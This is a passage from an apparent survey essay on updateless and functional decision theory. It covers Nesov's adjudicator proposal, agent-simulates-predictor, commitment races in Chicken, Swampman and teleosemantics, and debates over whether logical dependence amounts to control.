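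They also relax the assumption that each program sees the other's code. In their model, each program receives a probability distribution over its possible opponents, and this distribution depends on the actual opponent. If the distribution always identifies the opponent, the game is the ordinary open-source game. If it is the same for every opponent, the game is the ordinary prisoner's dilemma. In their experiments between these extremes, more information about the opponent increased both the cooperation that an equilibrium could sustain and the cooperation that emerged as more successful programs became more common. This gives one sense in which dependence can come in degrees. However, the model varies how much a program can learn about its opponent, and doesn't show how a crude guess would have changed if the agent's reasoning had been different.

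### Influencing someone who is not paying attention

FairBot's opponent has FairBot's code and acts on what it can prove from that code. But most agents elsewhere in the universe know nothing about any one of us. Nesov argues that choosing an action is a poor way to influence a computation that isn't already paying attention to you. He suggests finding a third computation that the other party might pay attention to, and paying attention to it too.

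Suppose A and C are too far apart ever to communicate. Each can do something that lowers its own utility by 1 and raises the other's by 3.

| | C helps | C does not help |
|---|---|---|
| **A helps** | A 2, C 2 | A −1, C 3 |
| **A does not help** | A 3, C −1 | A 0, C 0 |

If C's decision doesn't depend on anything about A, A loses 1 by helping and gains nothing. Now let D be a fairly simple decision procedure that both A and C can work out for themselves. D returns either "help" or "don't help", choosing the output that gives more to whichever party does worse. A and C can each decide to act on D's output, and that output can depend on whether they do. Assume that a party that ignores D does not help.

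| Parties that follow D | Lower payoff if D returns "help" | Lower payoff if D returns "don't help" | D's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Neither** | 0 | 0 | Makes no difference |
| **A only** | −1 | 0 | "Don't help" |
| **C only** | −1 | 0 | "Don't help" |
| **Both** | 2 | 0 | "Help" |

If A and C both follow D, each gets 2, though neither has influenced the other directly. Each has made its action depend on D in a way that D can take into account, which gives D a reason to return one output rather than another. D then determines both actions, and Nesov describes it as an adjudicator or contract between A and C.

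D needn't be certain that they follow it. Suppose D can establish that A does but assigns only probability *p* to C doing so. Returning "help" then has an expected payoff of 3*p* − 1 for A and 3 − *p* for C. A's payoff is the lower of the two and is positive if *p* is greater than one third.

The choice of D matters. A procedure that maximised the total payoff would return "help" even if only A followed it, because C gains 3 while A loses 1. It must also be hard to appear to follow D without doing so. If A could do this, D would return "help", C would help, and A would get 3. The scheme therefore still requires accurate reasoning about whether A and C follow D, but not about the rest of their minds.

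#### Are the correlations already there?

Nesov was responding to a different account, in which agents estimate how strongly their choices correlate with a distant agent's and act on that estimate. For example, two allies who follow EDT might be deciding whether to help C. Helping would reduce their utility by 1, but they hope C will do something that raises it by 3. One ally thinks C will do so with probability 0.9 if they help and 0.3 if they don't, which gives helping an expected value of 3 × (0.9 − 0.3) − 1 = 0.8. If the other puts these probabilities at 0.5 and 0.3, the expected value is −0.4.

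They cannot settle this by experiment, because they will either help or not, and they can never check the estimate for the option they reject. The account's remedy is to look at how the estimates are made. Each ally has rules of thumb for guessing the results of computations it can't carry out. The allies can test these rules on other mathematical questions, find out which do best, and hope that the same rules are good at judging C. But if they think too hard and work out what C actually does, their own choice is no longer evidence about it, and they lose their reason for helping.

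Finnveden's *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?* also treats correlations as facts to investigate. He argues that agents will spend some resources to learn whether they are correlated strongly enough for a deal to be worthwhile, if the amount is small and the evidence might change their decision. In his view, an EDT agent that rewrites itself would produce a successor that tries to benefit those with whom the original agent was correlated at the time of the rewrite, and that keeps looking for evidence about who they were.

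On Nesov's view, the parties set up correlations by deciding what to let influence them. He also holds that the arrangement can continue after A learns what C does. D's output depends on what D can establish about A and C, and A's later discoveries don't change that. Even an A that seems to have observed C's action may exist only in D's reasoning about how A would respond to such an observation. If A would stop following D after observing C's action, D can take this into account when choosing its output.

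Nesov's scheme still needs some correlation that nobody set up. A and C cannot discuss which procedure to follow, and if they choose different ones, nothing coordinates them. They must each choose D independently, presumably because they reason alike about what would make a good adjudicator. They need not be as similar as exact copies, and this weaker similarity may be easier to find among agents with different goals, but someone still has to estimate how likely it is.

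### Agent simulates predictor

An agent can also lose influence over another party by learning too much about it. In the "agent simulates predictor" problem, which Drescher described, Newcomb's predictor has much less computing power than the agent. The agent can simulate the predictor and so learn its prediction, while the predictor can only reason about the agent in general terms.

After running the predictor, the agent no longer regards the prediction as depending on its choice, so it takes both boxes to gain the extra $1,000, as a causal decision theorist would. The predictor can work this out without simulating anything, so it leaves the opaque box empty and the agent gets only $1,000. An agent too weak to run the predictor might have noticed only that the predictor reasons well about it, and so might have taken one box and received $1 million.

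*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* gives two formal versions. They use Peano arithmetic (PA) and ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. ZFC can prove that everything PA proves is true. In both, the predictor looks for a proof of what the agent will do and fills the box if it finds a proof that the agent will one-box. The agent searches from the best payoff down, starting with $1,001,000, like the algorithm in *Two Attempts*.

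In the version where the agent succeeds, the predictor searches all proofs in PA, while the agent searches proofs in ZFC up to a certain length. The agent's run is finite, so PA can prove how it ends by writing out every step. ZFC can also prove that PA is reliable. ZFC therefore has a short proof that the agent takes one box if and only if PA proves that it does. From this, the agent proves that one-boxing pays $1,000,000. If ZFC is consistent, the agent finds no proof that anything pays more, so it takes one box, and the predictor fills that box.

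In the other version, the agent searches for proofs in PA and the predictor searches in ZFC. The predictor's search is now limited, so the agent can trace all of it in PA and prove what is in the box. If the box is full, the agent proves that two-boxing pays $1,001,000 and takes both. If it is empty, the agent proves that two-boxing pays $1,000, finds no proof of anything better, and again takes both. The predictor can quickly prove in ZFC that the agent will two-box, so it leaves the box empty.

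The two versions differ in more than computing power. In the version that goes badly, the agent relies on PA, which cannot prove that ZFC is consistent, so the agent cannot prove that its predictor is reliable. A commenter suggested that taking both boxes might then be the right choice, but still worried that the agent can prove that one-boxing pays nothing and cannot prove that it pays a million.

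#### Losing to a weaker player

*Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* describes a game of Slepnev's that doesn't raise that doubt. A human and a UDT agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote down. Otherwise, neither gets anything. The agent can simulate the human perfectly. The human cannot simulate the agent, but she knows that it will predict her number and choose the best reply. So she writes 9, the agent writes 1, and they receive $9 and $1.

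Soares and Fallenstein find it unsatisfactory that better prediction harms the agent, and compare the human's position to a first-mover advantage. If the agent would write 5 whatever it predicted, a human who knew this would do best to write 5 too. By adjusting its number to hers, the agent lets her choose how to divide the money.

In both games, the agent goes wrong by treating the result of its simulation as fixed when it compares its options. The knowledge itself is not harmful, since an agent that ran Newcomb's predictor and took one box anyway would get the million, provided that the predictor could foresee this. UDT already avoids this mistake with observations such as the result of a coin toss, but the prediction comes from a calculation, and a proof-searching agent uses whatever it manages to prove. So besides not updating on observations, the agent must compare its policies without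 using some of the logical facts it could work out.

In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, Demski (2017) considers having an agent choose its policy early, before it has done much calculation. The policy can still include calculating things later and responding to the results. The timing is difficult because the early estimates of a logical inductor, the market for mathematical bets, are chaotic and may lead to a terrible policy. But if the agent waits for them to improve, it may learn facts it ought to ignore. Demski looks for a principled way to avoid both dangers.

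### Soto's objection

Soto (2024) argues in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* that no general answer exists. Suppose Omega plays counterfactual mugging with the trillionth digit of pi instead of a coin, asking for money if the digit is even and paying out if it is odd. As with the coin, an agent that updates will refuse to pay once it knows the result. But mathematical knowledge is useful for many purposes, so the agent cannot simply avoid learning any. Soto sees a basic conflict between the benefits of using information and the strategic benefits of ignoring it.

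Mathematical muggings are presumably rare, but Soto thinks bargaining often has the same structure. The standard example is the game of Chicken, in which each player can either act aggressively or yield. The payoffs here are illustrative.

| | Other yields | Other is aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| **Player yields** | 2 each | Player 1, other 4 |
| **Player is aggressive** | Player 4, other 1 | 0 each |

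If a player plans to find out what the opponent is doing and be aggressive only if the opponent yields, an opponent who knows this will be aggressive, and the player will get 1. The player could instead commit to aggression before learning anything. If the opponent would then back down with probability *q*, committing has an expected payoff of 4*q*, which is more than 1 whenever *q* exceeds one quarter. Two players who each put *q* at one half will both commit, and both will get 0.

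This is called a *commitment race*. The players don't need to observe each other, since a player may realise that its opponent will be aggressive just by thinking about the opponent's incentives. A player might therefore commit after a few seconds' thought, for fear of discovering a reason to yield. Each player is maximising expected value according to its starting beliefs, as updateless theories recommend.

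Soto argues that an agent can't solve the problem by learning everything and then deciding what to use. If that decision depends on everything the agent has learned, an opponent can exploit the dependence. If it doesn't, the agent made the decision beforehand and was updateless about it all along. Greater intelligence may not help much either. Soto compares bargaining to playing Go against a copy of oneself, which does not get easier as one improves because the copy improves too.

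#### Replies

Yudkowsky objected in the comments that updateless agents have no need to fear information. Such an agent responds to new facts as its earlier self would have wanted, so it can learn that an opponent is aggressive without having to yield. Soto agreed and said he had been simplifying when he described agents as scared to learn. The hard part is deciding whether to let an action depend on a piece of information, which an agent has to do from its starting beliefs. Agents with different starting beliefs may decide differently and end up in conflict.

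Yudkowsky is right about what updatelessness means, and his correction removes the odd idea that an agent should avoid information. But it doesn't stop the race to commit. In the example above, both players could read each other's minds after committing and still get 0, because each had already decided not to yield, whatever it learned.

Another commenter proposed a policy to discourage such commitments. The players should first try to agree on a fair arrangement, such as tossing a coin to decide who yields, which gives each an expected payoff of 2.5 here. If one player then discovers that the opponent has committed to aggression, that player should also be aggressive with some probability *s*. The opponent's expected payoff is then 4(1 − *s*), which is less than 2.5 if *s* is greater than 3/8. If *s* is 0.4, the opponent's expected payoff is 2.4, less than from the coin toss, and the player's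 is 0.6 instead of the 1 from yielding.

The policy works if the opponent can foresee it and accepts the coin toss as fair. Soto questioned the second condition. An opponent with a different idea of fairness might use the same method to punish any arrangement too far from that idea, and both players would then punish each other.

A third suggestion was to update on the results of calculations but not on observations. This rule would never discourage an agent from thinking clearly, and for that its proponent was willing to lose the occasional mathematical mugging. Soto doubted that calculation can be sharply separated from observation, and suspected that other agents would exploit those who followed the rule. The rule would also fail in "agent simulates predictor", where the agent learns the prediction by calculating it.

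### Ignoring only what the parties do not share

Nesov approaches the question by asking whom the agent is trying to coordinate with. In the purest form of UDT, the agent chooses its policy as if it knew as little as possible. He thinks this is unworkable in practice, because an agent that knows almost nothing cannot calculate a good policy or perhaps even describe one. The agent therefore has to keep some of its knowledge and decide how much.

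His answer is to keep whatever is common knowledge among the parties that need to coordinate, meaning what they all know, know that the others know, and so on. He imagines turning this knowledge into a separate decision procedure, which serves as the adjudicator D. D has enough information to compare policies, but none that only one party has discovered. Each party follows the policy D selects, which may specify how that party should respond to its private information. Different groups share different knowledge, so an agent may need to ignore more when dealing with one group than with another.

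In "agent simulates predictor", the two parties share the rules of the game and a general understanding of how each of them reasons, but not the result of the agent's simulation. A procedure restricted to their common knowledge would compare one-boxing with two-boxing on the assumption that the prediction matches the choice, and would select one-boxing. The agent can still run the simulation, but it one-boxes anyway and gets the million. This also changes Demski's question about timing, because the agent chooses what to leave out based on who else knows it, regardless of when in the calculation it learned it.

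Unlike the predictor in that problem, which wants only to predict correctly, the human in the number game can gain by refusing to cooperate. She and the agent might share enough knowledge for an adjudicator to recommend 5 each, but she gets 9 if the agent keeps choosing the best reply to her number. She has a reason to accept the recommendation only if she believes the agent would not settle for 1.

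A further difficulty in Chicken is that there may be several possible adjudicators, each favouring a different division. Nesov says that an agent should choose which adjudicator to follow without looking at what it will decide. This prevents the agent from choosing an adjudicator for its favourable verdict. But agents that start with different beliefs about fairness could still pick different adjudicators in good faith, and if they have no common knowledge about which one to use, Soto's objection applies to that choice too.

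## Meaning without a causal history

When the distant agents A and C follow the adjudicator D, each thinks about a procedure that has never physically affected it. Nesov's scheme assumes this is possible. But many philosophers use a thought's physical history to explain what it is about, which makes it harder to see how a thought could be about something with no part in that history. The same question arises for words and actions. Nesov has suggested an answer that gives a sign's actual history no special importance.

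### What a state is for

According to the simplest causal theory, a mental state represents whatever causes it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, someone sees crumpled paper blowing down the street and takes it for a cat. Since both cats and crumpled paper can cause this mental state, it represents cats or crumpled paper, so the theory wrongly implies that the person has made no mistake.

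*Teleosemantics* allows for mistakes by basing a state's meaning on its function. Natural selection preserved hearts because they pumped blood, so pumping is the function even of a diseased heart that cannot pump. Similarly, a state can have the function of tracking cats and fail to track them.

The philosopher Fred Dretske explained representation in terms of indication. A state R indicates a condition C if, in the right circumstances, the probability of C given R is 1. A ringing doorbell indicates that someone is at the door, but it would stop doing so if squirrels started ringing doorbells. On his theory, R represents C if R acquired its role in controlling behaviour because it indicated C. If R later occurs without C, it misrepresents.

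Ruth Millikan looks instead at how other systems use the state. When a beaver splashes its tail, nearby beavers dive for cover. Diving helped their ancestors only when there was danger, so the splash means danger. A frog snaps at small, dark, moving things, but snapping helped frogs survive only when the thing was food. Millikan concludes that the frog's visual state means "frog food". Godfrey-Smith (1998), in *Semantics, teleological (teleosemantics)*, says that one advantage of such theories is that they explain error. He adds that they are controversial because they make an organism's present thoughts depend on its past.

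### Swampman

Donald Davidson illustrated this dependence in 1987 with a thought experiment. *On Swampkinds* (Millikan 2014) quotes the passage at the start. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp and destroys Davidson, standing nearby. By coincidence, it also turns the tree into an exact physical replica of him, called Swampman. Swampman moves into Davidson's house and seems to write philosophy, and nobody notices the difference. Davidson thought that Swampman could not recognise Davidson's friends, because he "never cognized anything in the first place", and that he meant nothing by the sounds he made.

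Davidson's theory was historical without being teleological, but teleosemantics leads to the same conclusion. Swampman has no ancestors and has never learned anything, so nothing in his head has a function. He therefore has no beliefs or desires, although he would pass any test that Davidson would. Everyone can agree that he does not remember Davidson's childhood, but it is much harder to accept that he does not even have false beliefs about it.

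The result is even harder to accept if what someone experiences depends only on the present state of their body. Swampman would then have a sensation of red whenever Davidson would, so presumably it would seem to him that he was seeing something red. That state already has content. Dretske avoided this conclusion by denying that Swampman is conscious.

The best defence of teleosemantics is that it is a scientific reduction, not a theory of what people would say about imaginary cases. Papineau's *The Status of Teleosemantics, or How to Stop Worrying about Swampman* compares it to the discovery that water is H₂O. An imaginary liquid that looked and tasted like water but had a different composition would not refute that discovery, and in Papineau's view an imaginary man who behaves like a thinker does not refute teleosemantics either. Dretske imagined a storm in a junkyard assembling a replica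 of his old car. The replica's "fuel gauge" does not move with the level of the fuel, but it is not broken, because nobody designed it to do anything.

A milder response is that Swampman's thoughts don't stay meaningless for long. Lalor (1998), in *Swampman, Etiology, and Content*, argues that his states come to have content, but still requires content to rest on structures that persist for the right kind of causal reason. Demski's post *Teleosemantics & Swampman* similarly suggests that as Swampman looks around and thinks, his brain improves the fit between his thoughts and the world, so the thoughts soon have a suitable history. Neither suggestion gives his first thought a meaning.

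### Explanations that never happened

Demski distinguishes two senses of "optimised". A thing is *historically* optimised if something, such as evolution or a designer, shaped it for a purpose. It is *structurally* optimised if one can predict many of its features by supposing that they serve that purpose. Swampman is optimised only in the structural sense. If that is enough for meaning, his thoughts have meaning, but so does "1+1=2" when gas particles drifting in space happen to spell it out. If meaning requires historical optimisation, neither has meaning. Demski sees a drawback to each view.

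Nesov replied in the comments on Demski's post that a thing's history is only one way to explain it. He calls any computation that would produce some data an *acausal explanation* of that data, whether or not the data came from it. He cites Solomonoff induction, which Arbital's *Solomonoff induction* describes as a way to predict sequences by Bayesian updating on a mixture of all computable probability distributions. AIXI weighs its programs this way, and a program *n* bits long starts with a weight of 2⁻ⁿ. The weight of a program that fits the data doesn't depend on whether the program actually ran.

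Things with different origins can share all or part of such an explanation. If the shared explanation is an agent, Nesov says, its decisions jointly control everything it explains. He thinks the right way to establish what a thing means is to represent it by whichever of its explanations matter for decisions.

This proposal takes up two paragraphs of a forum comment and is not backed by a worked-out theory, so applying it to Swampman requires steps that Nesov did not supply.

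1. Swampman says, "It's going to rain." The data to explain are his body and the sounds it makes.
2. One explanation is his real history. If the lightning's effects were random, a program for that history has to specify how each molecule happened to fall into place, which makes it extremely long.
3. Another is a program that runs a world in which Davidson grows up, learns English and looks at the sky. It produces the same body and the same sounds, and is presumably much shorter, because it does not have to list the molecules.
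4. This second program also explains what Davidson himself would have said. The reasoning that leads from dark clouds to "It's going to rain" is part of the explanation of both men's words.
5. That reasoning belongs to an agent. If it had reached a different conclusion, both men would have spoken differently.
6. Anyone who wants to predict Swampman, or to change his mind, should deal with that agent, for instance by pointing out that the clouds are moving away. Knowing about the lightning is no help.
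7. The explanation that matters for decisions is therefore the one in which the words are a forecast, and on Nesov's view that is what they mean.

A copy's choice gets its meaning in the same way. In the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy, the players' shared decision procedure explains both choices, whether an engineer or lightning made the copy. A related comment on *Who's afraid of acausal trades* observes that an agent's instances are already mostly coordinated, including those in mutually exclusive situations. Updateless policy selection uses this coordination but does not create coordination between agents that have never thought about each other.

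"Meaning" has two related senses here. For a decision procedure, the meaning of an action is what follows from choosing it. For Nesov, the meaning of a sign is the agent or other computation whose output would account for it. Both senses rely on the link between a computation and whatever depends on its output. An agent deciding what to do reasons from the computation to what depends on it, and someone interpreting a sign reasons in the opposite direction.

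### Too many explanations

Any finite piece of data has infinitely many explanations, since one can always add idle instructions to a program that outputs the data. A preference for short programs limits how much these longer versions count. If two programs fit the data and one is 10 bits longer, the longer one gets 1/1,024 of the other's weight.

The preference also applies to Demski's gas cloud. At the usual eight bits per character, "1+1=2" takes up 40 bits, so a program that simply prints it is only a little longer than that. A program that simulates someone who knows arithmetic would be far longer. By this measure, the best explanation of the message contains no agent, so the message means nothing. The hypothesis of a purpose does predict that one patch of gas very well, which is why Demski had doubted that structural optimisation could exclude the message, but the hypothesis takes more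 bits to state than it saves. The result could be different for an accurate textbook written in dust, because printing a million characters directly takes about eight million bits, and a program that includes an author might be shorter.

One of Demski's commenters reaches a similar verdict on the two cases for a different reason. The commenter holds that a state has content only if one mechanism produces it and another uses it, each playing the right causal role. These mechanisms need not have a history of selection. Swampman has a full set of them, while the dust has none. This account is simpler than Nesov's proposal and also needs no history, though the commenter admits that several mechanisms might qualify as the user of the same state.

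Simplicity does not fully settle which explanation to choose. A program's length depends on the programming language. Changing the language alters lengths by at most a fixed amount, which hardly matters for a lifetime of speech but can change which of two explanations of a single remark is shorter. There is also no general method for finding the shortest program. And the shortest explanation may contain the wrong agent. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* argues that the simplest way to predict someone in our universe might be to simulate another universe whose inhabitants are simulating ours. Those inhabitants could have reasons to alter their simulation in order to change the prediction. If so, their decisions bear on the data, and Nesov's account seems to make them part of what an ordinary remark means. He could answer that they don't matter for most decisions about the remark, but then he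 is choosing agents by their relevance, and he gives no rule for judging it.

Relevance also varies from one decision to the next. A meteorologist and a voice coach may care about different explanations of "It's going to rain." Nesov welcomes a connection with the *intentional stance*, Daniel Dennett's term for predicting a thing by treating it as an agent with beliefs and desires. A commenter on Demski's post wanted an account of meaning on which a state has its content whether or not anyone finds it useful to say so.

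Teleosemantics also has too many candidates for what a state means. The frog's visual state helped its ancestors get food by responding to something small, dark and moving. Millikan says that it means "frog food", while Karen Neander says that it means "small, dark, moving thing", because nothing in the frog's visual system responds to nutrition. Paul Pietroski invented creatures called kimu that like the sight of red and climb a hill each morning to see it, which happens to keep them away from predators called snorf. Millikan accepts that on her theory the kimu's state means "fewer snorf in this direction", even if no living kimu could recognise a snorf. Artiga, in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, argues that existing accounts cannot solve this problem, and offers a new version of teleosemantics that he thinks can. The candidates in these disputes are a few features of one known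 history, whereas the candidates on Nesov's account are all possible programs.

### Getting things wrong

Mistaken remarks are harder to account for. If someone says "that's a cat" about crumpled paper, the remark has explanations just as a true one would, and every explanation that Solomonoff induction keeps fits the data. Nesov does not explain in the comment what would make the remark a mistake.

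A preference for short programs gives part of an answer. Suppose a calculator's record contains 1,000 sums with four-digit answers, one of which a cosmic ray changed from 7336 to 7436. Given the questions, listing all the answers would take about 13,300 bits. A program that adds the numbers and then changes one digit of one answer is much shorter, since specifying the change takes only about 15 bits. The best explanation is then a rule plus an exception, and we can call the exception an error. This would not work with a single sum, because a program that prints 7436 is shorter than one that describes addition and the exception.

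But suppose that the calculator's wiring never carries a digit, so it always gives 7226 for 6288 + 1048. The shortest explanation of its record is then "add each column and ignore the carry". The record has no exceptions to this rule, so by that explanation the calculator makes no errors. Under teleosemantics, it has been wrong all along because someone built it to add, just as a heart that has never pumped properly is still defective.

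Nesov's best reply would be to look for functions inside the explanation. The short program that produces Swampman runs through a world with evolution and learning, and in that world Davidson's state for cats has the function of tracking cats. When Swampman applies this state to crumpled paper, he is wrong by the standard of that history, which explains him well but is not his own. The best explanation of the whole calculator, including its plus key and its packaging, probably contains an engineer who wanted it to add. This reply handles both cases, but it takes its account of error from teleosemantics and changes only which history counts.

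A teleosemanticist can also accept everything Nesov says about influence and still deny that Swampman means anything. If lightning duplicated a player in the prisoner's dilemma, the duplicate's choice would match the player's from the first moment, before the duplicate had any history. An agent that cared about the outcome would have to take the match into account, but this dependence doesn't imply that the duplicate's thoughts are about prisons or money. An account of meaning has to connect the reasoning that explains "It's going to rain" to the rain itself. For a decision theorist who only needs to know what depends on a choice, the reasoning is enough, and Nesov's indifference to history is an advantage. As a theory of what words and thoughts are about, his proposal still needs an account of how the explaining agent's own thoughts come to be about rain.

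## Whether logical influence is real influence

Two people can agree about everything that logically depends on a choice and still disagree about whether the person choosing influences any of it. UDT's formulas only rank outputs and policies, so they don't settle that disagreement. People who accept the theory's recommendations have explained them in at least four ways. The agent may be controlling events it does not cause, only learning which world it lives in, following good advice about commitments or about what kind of agent to be, or keeping its own decisions from working against one another. These explanations rest on different assumptions and sometimes imply different choices.

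### Control over what a copy does

Suppose two copies of a deterministic program receive identical inputs while too far apart for any signal to pass between them. The first copy can always get the second to say a particular word by saying that word, but it cannot get the second to say a different word from its own.

The program has a similar influence over Monday. If it cooperates on Friday, an unmodified archived copy from Monday will also cooperate when someone later runs it on Friday's inputs. The program has not changed Monday in the sense of making one thing true and then another, but nobody changes a deterministic future in that sense either. Nesov made this point in reply to the objection "it is already determined".

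An agent playing practice rounds of Newcomb's problem for toy money could toss coins, or reach for one box and grab the second at the last moment, and still find that the prediction was right every time. It would soon feel that the contents of the opaque box were up to it. But this requires a predictor that is right however the agent decides. A cruder method that predicts only how people respond to a real million dollars would fail in the practice rounds and succeed when the money was real. The agent would then still have a reason to take one box, but much less reason to feel that it controlled what was inside.

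Some people have tried to get the same choice out of ordinary causation. If the predictor works by simulating the agent, the agent may be the simulation. Suppose it gives that a probability of one half and cares only about the money the original receives. If it is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to fill the box. If it is the original, taking one box costs $1,000. One-boxing is therefore better by

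½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $499,500,

and CDT recommends it. But if each instance cares only about its own money, the simulation has nothing to gain, and one-boxing is worse by $500. Nor does uncertainty about which copy one is give a selfish player a causal reason to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics*, a LessWrong post from 2026, adds that FDT is also meant to change people's choices when the predictor is right only 60% of the time, which hardly requires a detailed simulation.

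According to the post, Joe Carlsmith has explored the idea that a choice can settle the past, and Soares has been the most explicit about what such claims involve. Soares distinguishes a person from the decision algorithm the person runs. Two strangers who see that a game is simple may do the same short calculation and make the same move. The calculation explains both moves, and neither stranger controls the other. If they each drew a picture instead, the pictures would not match, because drawing depends on details of a person that the calculation leaves out. Likewise, a predictor needs to reproduce only the small part of someone that chooses between taking one box and taking two.

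On this view, the algorithm controls what happens after each place and time where it runs, and nothing before the earliest, so no influence travels backwards in time. The unusual claim is that a single decision has several locations. Whether the person at the boxes influences the prediction then depends on whether that person is the algorithm.

On *Anthony DiGiovanni's Shortform*, one commenter argues that viewing oneself as an algorithm involves no extra assumption, because algorithms can simulate everything physical and so a physical view of oneself is a special case of an algorithmic one. DiGiovanni considers the two views distinct, and the commenter's argument does not refute this. An algorithm might describe a person completely even if the person is not present wherever it runs.

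The identification is hardest to defend when the agent has already seen the result of the prediction. In an example from *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics*, a nearly perfect predictor threatens to reveal an embarrassing secret unless his victim pays $100. Making the threat costs him a little, and he makes it only if he predicts that she will pay. Under FDT, the victim should refuse. One could say that she may be the algorithm in the blackmailer's head, in which case refusing prevents the threat. But she is having the experience of reading the threat, and to reach FDT's answer in general, she must not treat that experience as any evidence that it is actually occurring, since even a slight update would make paying more attractive than FDT allows. The post describes this as more radical than doubting one's senses and reports that the people its author spoke to did not want to defend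 it.

### Learning which world is actual

*Decisions are not about changing the world* explains decisions without appealing to control, on the premise that physics does not allow an agent to change the world by deciding to. On this view, what feels like choosing is discovering which possible world is actual, much as a passenger in a car sees new scenery. To analyse a problem, one lists the possible worlds with their probabilities and utilities, and notes which kind of agent lives in the good ones.

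Parfit's hitchhiker illustrates this. An agent is dying in the desert. A driver will take her to the city if the driver believes that she will then withdraw $1,000 and hand it over. The driver detects lies with 99% accuracy but cannot enforce the payment. Dying is as bad as losing $1,000,000. The post assumes that the driver never mistakes an honest passenger for a liar.

| World | Probability, given the kind of agent | Value |
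|---|---|---|
| **She pays, and the driver believed her** | 1 | −$1,000 |
| **She would refuse, and the driver detects this** | 0.99 | −$1,000,000 |
| **She refuses, and the driver was fooled** | 0.01 | $0 |

Agents who pay lose $1,000, while agents who refuse lose $990,000 on average. The best possible outcome comes from refusing, but very few agents who refuse get it. The post applies the same reasoning to Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes and calls the word "transparent" superfluous, because agents who would take both boxes rarely see the million.

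One commenter found the comparison with a passenger odd, since people really do steer cars. That is a fair complaint about the wording, but a more damaging objection in the comments is based on a game in which two players each pick 0 or 1. If the first picks *x* and the second picks *y*, the first receives 9*y* − *x* and the second receives 10*x* − *y*.

| | Second picks 0 | Second picks 1 |
|---|---|---|
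| **First picks 0** | 0, 0 | 9, −1 |
| **First picks 1** | −1, 10 | 8, 9 |

If the players were exact copies, symmetry would rule out the two cells in which they choose differently. But these players have different payoffs, so even if they reason by the same method, they are solving different problems, and symmetry doesn't rule out any cell. To find out which worlds are possible, the first player has to work out what the second would do. The second is also listing possible worlds and has to work out what the first would do, so neither ever finishes.

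The post's author replied that listing worlds does not require simulating anyone. He counted four worlds and said that learning more about the players would reveal how likely each one is. His calculation multiplied the probabilities of the two players' choices, which treats the choices as independent. But if they are independent, picking 1 always leaves a player worse off by 1, so both pick 0. The post's argument that twins cooperate had assumed the choices were dependent. Listing worlds therefore gives the right answer once someone has decided which combinations of choices are possible, which is what a theory of logical dependence is meant to determine. The author also replied that he had not proposed a way of making decisions.

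The method also does not specify which worlds belong on the list. In the same discussion, its author called counterfactual mugging trivial, because the agent who keeps her $100 lives in the better world. That is true if the list includes only the worlds that remain after the coin toss. But with transparent boxes, he had counted worlds that the agent could see she was not in, and counting such worlds in the mugging too would favour paying. So the idea that deciding is learning is compatible with UDT but does not support its refusal to update.

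In the discussion of *A basic argument against free will*, a critic quotes a later proposal that rejects both causal and logical counterfactuals, the latter because they would have to be illogical. The critic asks why a decision theory needs to do more than consider hypotheses. Often it does not, but the five-and-ten problem arises when an agent considers a hypothesis about its own action, so something has to govern what the agent infers from that hypothesis.

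### Advice about what kind of agent to be

Perhaps CDT is about what an agent should do now, while UDT and its relatives are about what sort of agent it is good to be. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz accepts much of the newer theories' account of what sort of agent it is good to be, but denies that it bears on what an agent should do now.

Schwarz's main example is a blackmail victim who can avoid ruin by paying $1. The blackmailer is very good at predicting people but not infallible, and the victim will never be in such a situation again. Under FDT, the victim should refuse, because people who refuse are rarely blackmailed. Schwarz calls this insane, because the victim is already facing blackmail: "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." He admits that this is not much of an argument, since neither side can prove its verdict from premises that the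 other accepts.

Schwarz is more effective against the claim that FDT agents do better. Among agents facing the same choice, such as whether to pay the blackmailer, CDT agents do better. FDT agents do better if one also counts how often each kind of agent faces that choice. An engineer designing an agent for a whole lifetime would use the second measure, but she would not build an FDT agent for a world in which someone offered bad options to FDT agents and good ones to everyone else. Yudkowsky and Soares exclude such worlds as unfair, and Schwarz replies that their notion of fairness already favours their theory. A causal theorist could call Newcomb's problem unfair too, since the payoff depends on a box that the agent cannot affect.

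Schwarz also describes a case where FDT seems to make life worse:

1. Someone knows that having a child would make him miserable.
2. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT.
3. If FDT recommended against having a child, he would probably not exist.
4. He would rather exist miserably than not exist.
5. So FDT tells him to have a child.

A CDT agent in his position remains childless and is happier. One of Schwarz's readers objected that the story is inconsistent if every ancestor certainly followed FDT, because the first of them would have had no reason to accept the misery. Schwarz replied that he meant the connection with the father to be only probable. In that version, CDT agents do better on average among people who exist, but this average leaves out the man's chance of existing, which he also cares about.

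An engineer who wants agents to resist blackmail can also change what they want. A causal agent with enough pride will refuse to pay. In Schwarz's prisoner's dilemma, twins serve five years each if both confess and one year each if neither does. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other serves ten years. A prisoner who minds her twin's years as much as her own never does worse by staying silent, because their total is two years instead of ten if her twin is silent, and ten either way if her twin confesses. This explains why evolution might produce cooperative creatures even if FDT is false, but it doesn't help a selfish agent decide what to do.

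Schwarz also questions what an agent supposes when it uses FDT. It supposes that FDT gives a certain output, which is different from supposing that the agent performs the act. When a blackmail victim evaluates refusing, the scenario that makes refusing attractive is one in which no threat is made, so there is nothing to refuse. The supposition can also be mathematically false. An agent that makes a false one presumably remains certain of the axioms of arithmetic while rejecting something that follows from them, so its beliefs violate the laws of probability. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that they can easily adapt a standard result that derives expected utility from rules for rational preference, but Schwarz doubts this because the result assumes coherent probabilities.

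He asks why the agent should not instead suppose that it is the kind of agent who chooses a given option. Such agents exist, so the supposition is not impossible. This would bring FDT close to older proposals by the philosophers Justin Fisher and David Gauthier, who evaluate dispositions. But a copy's choice may then stay fixed, which is the same problem Yudkowsky and Soares met when they considered varying the agent's decision function.

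#### Commitments made in advance

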